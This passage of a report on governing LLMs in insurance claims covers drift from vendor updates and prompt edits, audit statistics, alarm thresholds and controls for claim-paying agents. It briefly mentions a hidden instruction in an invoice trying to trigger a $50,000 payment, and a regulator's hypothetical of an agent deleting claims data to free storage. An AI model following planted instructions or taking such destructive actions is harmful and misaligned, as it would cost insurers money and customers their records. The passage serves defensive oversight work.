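The files an LLM processes change with the weather, the economy and the people who send them. An LLM tested on summer claims may not receive a frozen-pipe claim until January, and when a chain of repair shops redesigns its invoices, thousands of files change at once.

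The insurer's own staff change the system's instructions and the documents it retrieves. If the search software keeps fetching last year's policy form, the LLM may read the form correctly and still apply an exclusion that the customer's policy no longer contains.

The vendor can change more than the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists system prompts, safety filters, retrieval, routing and computing budgets among the parts that a provider can alter without changing the model's public name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. Switching hosts can also matter, because Microsoft's Azure filters content by default in ways that OpenAI's own service does not, which could affect files that describe violent injuries.

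Staff also change how they use the output. In July 2026 Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries told regulators that summaries of an adjuster's 10 to 20 notes need less governance because the adjuster can review the notes, according to NAIC (2026) minutes. That is reasonable only while adjusters do review them. If they opened the notes on 90% of claims in March and 30% in December, more errors would reach customers even if the LLM performed as before. Imsirovic of AM Best described to regulators how companies drift into this, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). A pilot works, more people start using the tool, they use it for more tasks, and the company realises only later that the surrounding process was never updated to match.

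The NAIC's Supplement defines "model drift" as a decline in performance caused by differences between the training data and the data in use. This definition covers a decline caused by a new kind of claim, but not one caused by a vendor's update, an edited prompt or an adjuster who has stopped checking the model's output. Insurers should monitor for all four causes.

### Measured changes in deployed models

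The best recent evidence on whether a dated model version behaves the same over time comes from outside insurance. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had LLMs decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The overall pattern of nine measured effects changed significantly between the two dates. The model's preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and its preference for French names disappeared. However, no change in an individual effect passed the strictest statistical test, and it's impossible to tell from the outputs what the provider had changed. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and found no detectable further change.

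Replacing a model can change the form its bias takes. DeepSeek's 2025 model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor was 33 points more likely to fund them but gave them only about €9,400 more. If bias in a claims model shifted in a similar way, from lower payments to more denials, an insurer that checked only payment amounts could miss it.

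Insurers will have to replace their models fairly often. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service used in the study. OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth in January 2027.

Other cases were more abrupt. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that found a strong effect in May 2026 but none in eight repeat runs in June. The paper infers that the provider silently updated the model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful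 behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In that case, the provider was free to assign the name to a newer version.

The clearest account of a decline concerns Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, which worsened in spring 2026 because of problems in the product built around the models. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and introduced a caching bug on 26 March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to write less, which hurt the quality of the code, and removed the instruction four days later. Anthropic wrote that users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) reported that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the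 prompt changes.

A claims manager could easily make the same edit, since asking for shorter summaries seems harmless. However, the LLM has to leave something out to shorten a summary, and omissions are already the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Late and selective feedback

An insurer may not learn that it wrongly denied a claim until an appeal weeks later, a reopening of the claim months later, or a court case years later. *Huskey v. State Farm* was filed in December 2022, and the parties were still exchanging evidence more than three years later.

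Most errors never surface. A customer who receives $2,000 too much has no reason to complain, and one who receives too little may not know it. In underwriting, if the insurer wrongly declines an applicant, that person buys a policy elsewhere, and the insurer never learns they were a good risk. If an LLM wrongly records a smoker as a non-smoker, the insurer may find out only when the customer dies, perhaps 30 years later.

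The number of appeals also varies too much from month to month to reveal a moderate problem. Suppose the hypothetical insurer denies 20,000 claims a year and customers appeal 12% of the denials, or about 200 a month. Suppose also that about 17 denials a month are wrongful, and a vendor's update triples that number to 50. If 12% of the 33 additional wrongly denied customers appeal, the insurer receives only four more appeals a month, while chance typically moves the total by about 14 (the square root of 200). Even if half of them appealed, the increase of about 17 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

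Comparing the LLM's suggestions with adjusters' final decisions can be misleading as well as noisy. If adjusters became careless and accepted every suggestion, agreement would rise to 100% and the LLM would appear to have improved.

Complaints are still useful as leads. A single complaint about a misread exclusion should prompt a search for other claims whose outcome depended on the same exclusion. But complaints, like appeals, can't provide an error rate.

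### Random audits and alarms

The insurer can get an unbiased estimate of the LLM's error rate by having experts check a random sample of recent files each month. Suppose the LLM normally makes material errors on 2% of files and reviewers audit 300 files a month, which takes 75 hours at 15 minutes a file. They should expect to find six files with errors on average, but chance will produce three in some months and ten in others. The insurer therefore needs a control limit, a count high enough that chance alone would rarely produce it.

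Suppose the limit is 14. If the error rate stays at 2%, the binomial distribution gives a 0.3% chance of finding 14 or more errors in a month, or about one false alarm in 25 years. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, reviewers will find 12 errors a month on average, which is still below the limit. The alarm then sounds in only 32% of months and takes an average of 3.2 months to sound. The insurer handles about 16,700 files a month, so it will process about 53,000 files in that time. About 2,100 of them will contain material errors, twice the normal number.

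A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. With this limit, an insurer could truthfully tell an examiner that it audits its LLM every month and has never had an alarm, even though the error rate has been double the approved level since the previous quarter.

### Detecting a rise sooner

The simplest remedy is to lower the limit. An alarm at 11 errors would detect the doubled rate in half the time, but would also give a false alarm about once every two years. That seems acceptable if a false alarm takes only a week to investigate, but not if staff learn to ignore alarms.

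A cumulative method uses evidence from earlier months. In a common version, the CUSUM chart, the insurer keeps a running total. Each month it adds the number of errors found and subtracts 9, which is halfway between the 6 expected at the normal rate and the 12 expected at the doubled rate. If the total falls below zero, the insurer resets it to zero. A total of 5 or more triggers the alarm.

Suppose reviewers find 12 errors in one month and 11 in the next. Neither count reaches 14, but the total rises to 3 and then 5, which triggers the alarm in the second month. The chart requires no additional reviewing time, though it is harder to explain to a claims manager than a simple limit.

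| Monthly audit | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Average files before an alarm at 4% | Reviewing hours a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 files, alarm at 14 errors | One in 25 years | 53,000 | 75 |
| 300 files, running total | One in 17 years | 39,000 | 75 |
| 300 files, alarm at 11 errors | One in 2 years | 25,000 | 75 |
| 1,000 files, alarm at 34 errors | One in more than 30 years | 20,000 | 250 |

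Targeted audits can work much better than random ones when errors are concentrated in one type of claim. Suppose claims that depend on an exclusion make up 5% of files, and an update raises the LLM's error rate on them from 4% to 44%. This alone doubles the overall rate from 2% to 4%. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of these claims. If the insurer instead reserves 60 of its 300 monthly audits for them, reviewers would find about 26 errors a month after the update, up from two or three. If they count errors weekly and set an alarm at nine, they would probably notice the change within two weeks, after about 8,000 files.

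Targeting makes other problems harder to detect. With 240 random files left and the limit set to give a similar rate of false alarms, the chance of noticing a general doubling of the error rate in any one month falls from 32% to about 25%. Targeting also works only if the insurer has correctly guessed where the errors will appear, so it should never replace random auditing entirely.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. A storm that fills one month's sample with similar claims could set off the alarm even if neither the LLM nor the staff has changed. The insurer should still act, because those customers are getting wrong suggestions, but rolling back the latest update would not help them.

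### Rerunning fixed test files

Audits measure errors that have already happened. To catch a bad update before it affects customers, the insurer can run a fixed set of files with known answers through the system after every change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLMs safely, recommends pairing this set with fresh files that reflect new conditions. If the insurer uses only the fixed set, staff may tune the prompt to those files, and the tests won't cover this year's policy forms.

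*RADE* also suggests a simple measure of change, the share of files on which two successive versions produce different outcomes. If 20 of 500 suggestions change between pay, pay part and deny, the measure is 4%. The changes may be improvements, so a person should read them. The measure misses any change that leaves the outcome the same, such as when a summary now omits a diagnosis but the suggested outcome is still payment. The insurer therefore has to score the summaries as well.

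An alarm based on this measure must allow for random variation between runs. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that two early OpenAI models gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of questions when these were repeated. If 14 of 500 suggestions (2.8%) normally change between runs, chance typically moves that count by about 4 (the square root of 14), so it would be reasonable to set the alarm to trigger at more than 26 changes.

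Because vendors don't always announce changes, the insurer should also rerun the files on a schedule, perhaps every week. At the $0.50 to $5 per claim that Lieberthal and colleagues reported, 500 files would cost $250 to $2,500 a run. A much smaller set can miss a fault that affects only some requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes automatic gates to block updates that fail a customer's tests, cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests at one provider. At the 16% rate, there is a 42% chance that none of five test files would be affected.

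### Revalidation triggers and agreed actions

A revalidation trigger is a change, named in advance, that requires the insurer to test the system again. The hypothetical insurer might agree on these:

| Trigger | Required test | Until the system passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model or new host | Full reference set, including name swaps | Keep using the old version |
| Edited prompt or search software | Fixed files and 100 fresh ones | Keep using the old version |
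| Unexplained changes in the weekly rerun | Experts read every changed file | Adjusters read the affected types of claim in full |
| Audit alarm | Targeted audit to find the cause | The LLM makes no suggestions on those claims |
| New policy form | New files that use the form | Adjusters handle those claims without the LLM |
| Adjusters open far fewer files | Planted errors | A second adjuster reviews a sample of denials |

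An insurer needs to test its model both on a schedule and whenever the provider announces a change. Facchini argues for auditing when the model changes instead of on a schedule, but the same study found that no provider's contract guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. An insurer that tested only when notified would miss unannounced changes.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers run a full new evaluation after a large change in capability, update documentation after measurable drift, and only log a disclosure after a change to a component such as the system prompt. An insurer should be stricter about component changes, because the decline in Claude Code came partly from one added instruction.

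Agreeing on the actions in advance matters because a claims manager with 800 files arriving every day will be under pressure to keep the system running, and can always find a reason to wait for another month of data. AM Best's slides, published by the NAIC, recommend tying evaluations to set levels of evidence for releasing a system, escalating a problem or returning to an earlier version.

The insurer can also limit the damage by introducing updates gradually, as Anthropic decided to do after its problems with Claude Code. The new version might handle 40 of the 800 daily files for two weeks, while adjusters read all 400 of those files in full. If the update raised the error rate to 4%, adjusters would already be reading the roughly 16 files that contained an error.

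After a real alarm, the insurer also has a duty to the customers already affected, so it needs to find their files. Rereading 53,000 files at 15 minutes each would take more than 13,000 hours. If the insurer still has access to the earlier version, it can run the same files through it and reread only those where the two versions' suggestions differ. If 5% differ, the work falls to about 660 hours. This would miss errors that left the suggestion unchanged, so reviewers should also read a sample of the rest.

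### AM Best's five factors

No insurer can audit every tool this closely. To help decide where to concentrate, it can use the five factors that Imsirovic proposed in August 2026: importance, autonomy, explainability, speed of change and dependence on a third party. He presented them for discussion, and they are not part of AM Best's rating criteria.

The system's importance and autonomy determine how quickly the insurer needs to notice a problem, and so how many files it should audit. A system that a vendor's update can change overnight needs frequent reruns of the fixed files, while an annual check might be enough for a GLM that changes only when an actuary refits it. An insurer that depends on a third party may not be able to return to an earlier version. If nobody can explain the system's results, an alarm will take longer to investigate, which is a reason to restrict the system's use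 sooner.

In AM Best's slides, controls accumulate as systems become more capable:

| Type of system | Controls it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Predictive, such as a fraud score | Independent validation, bias tests, drift limits with revalidation triggers, documentation, audit rights in vendor contracts |
| Generative, such as claim summaries | Records of prompt versions, limits on sensitive data, human review matched to the risk, tests of each update before release |
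| Agentic, such as automated payment | Limits on tasks, approval levels for each action, tests after any change in capability, full action logs, a tested way to stop and roll back, named people who can override |

An agent that pays claims needs every control in the table, because it may rely on a fraud score and a summary before it acts. In its slides, AM Best ranks agents that route and pay claims high on both impact and autonomy, and places them in the "most demanding governance zone".

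The factors have no scores or weights, so two insurers could apply them to the same tool and reach different conclusions. They are more useful for deciding which systems to monitor most closely than for judging whether the monitoring is adequate.

### Agents that pay claims or change policies

Monthly audits are too infrequent for an agent that acts without human review. Suppose the hypothetical insurer lets an agent pay 400 small claims a day, averaging $1,000 each after a $500 deductible. An update then causes the agent to stop subtracting the deductible. The insurer overpays $200,000 a day, or $4 million over the 20 working days before the next audit.

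A limit on the total paid each day would stop this much sooner. The agent normally pays $400,000 a day. If the payment software stops at $480,000, it will have paid 320 claims of $1,500 and overpaid by $160,000. The insurer also needs a daily minimum that triggers a check. An agent that subtracted the deductible twice would pay only $200,000 a day, and the customers who lost $500 each might never complain. A storm could also push legitimate payments up to the maximum, so someone needs the authority to check the claims and raise that limit.

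Permissions should depend on the action. Imsirovic distinguished looking up information from changing coverage or issuing a payment. The agent might read any policy, pay up to $2,500 on a claim, and need a person's approval to deny one or cancel a policy. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt is only more text for the LLM to process. If the payment system rejects anything above $2,500, a hidden instruction in an invoice can't trigger a $50,000 payment. The limit should apply to the total paid on a claim, or the agent could still pay $50,000 in 20 payments of $2,500.

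Action logs need testing too. Each month, someone could choose ten payments and try to reconstruct them from the log alone. Any payment they can't explain points to a gap in the log that an examiner might otherwise find first.

Some actions are much harder to reverse than others. An insurer that underpays a customer by $500 can pay the rest tomorrow, but recovering a $500 overpayment from a customer who has spent it is difficult and unpopular. Cancelling a homeowner's policy by mistake is worse if the house burns down before anyone notices. According to the NAIC's minutes of the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance division gave the extreme example of an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims data to free up storage space. An insurer should not let an agent delete records at all, but it can make many other actions reversible by delaying them. Holding each payment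 for a day would give it time to cancel the whole batch after an alarm, though every customer would wait a day longer.

A kill switch, which stops the agent, is useful only if the insurer knows how to handle the work it interrupts. Some claims will be half finished, with a payment approved but not sent or a policy changed but no letter written. The insurer should practise stopping the agent, completing or undoing the unfinished work, and returning to the last approved version. Connecticut's proposal to require a means of halting unauthorized actions would cover the first of these three tasks.

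Mary Block of Vermont's insurance department compared this planning with preparing for the sudden loss of a key employee. The hypothetical insurer would need to replace more than one person, because handling 400 small claims a day by hand, at 15 minutes each, takes 100 hours, or a full day's work for about 13 adjusters. If the insurer has already let those adjusters go, its managers will be reluctant to use the switch even when the alarm is real.
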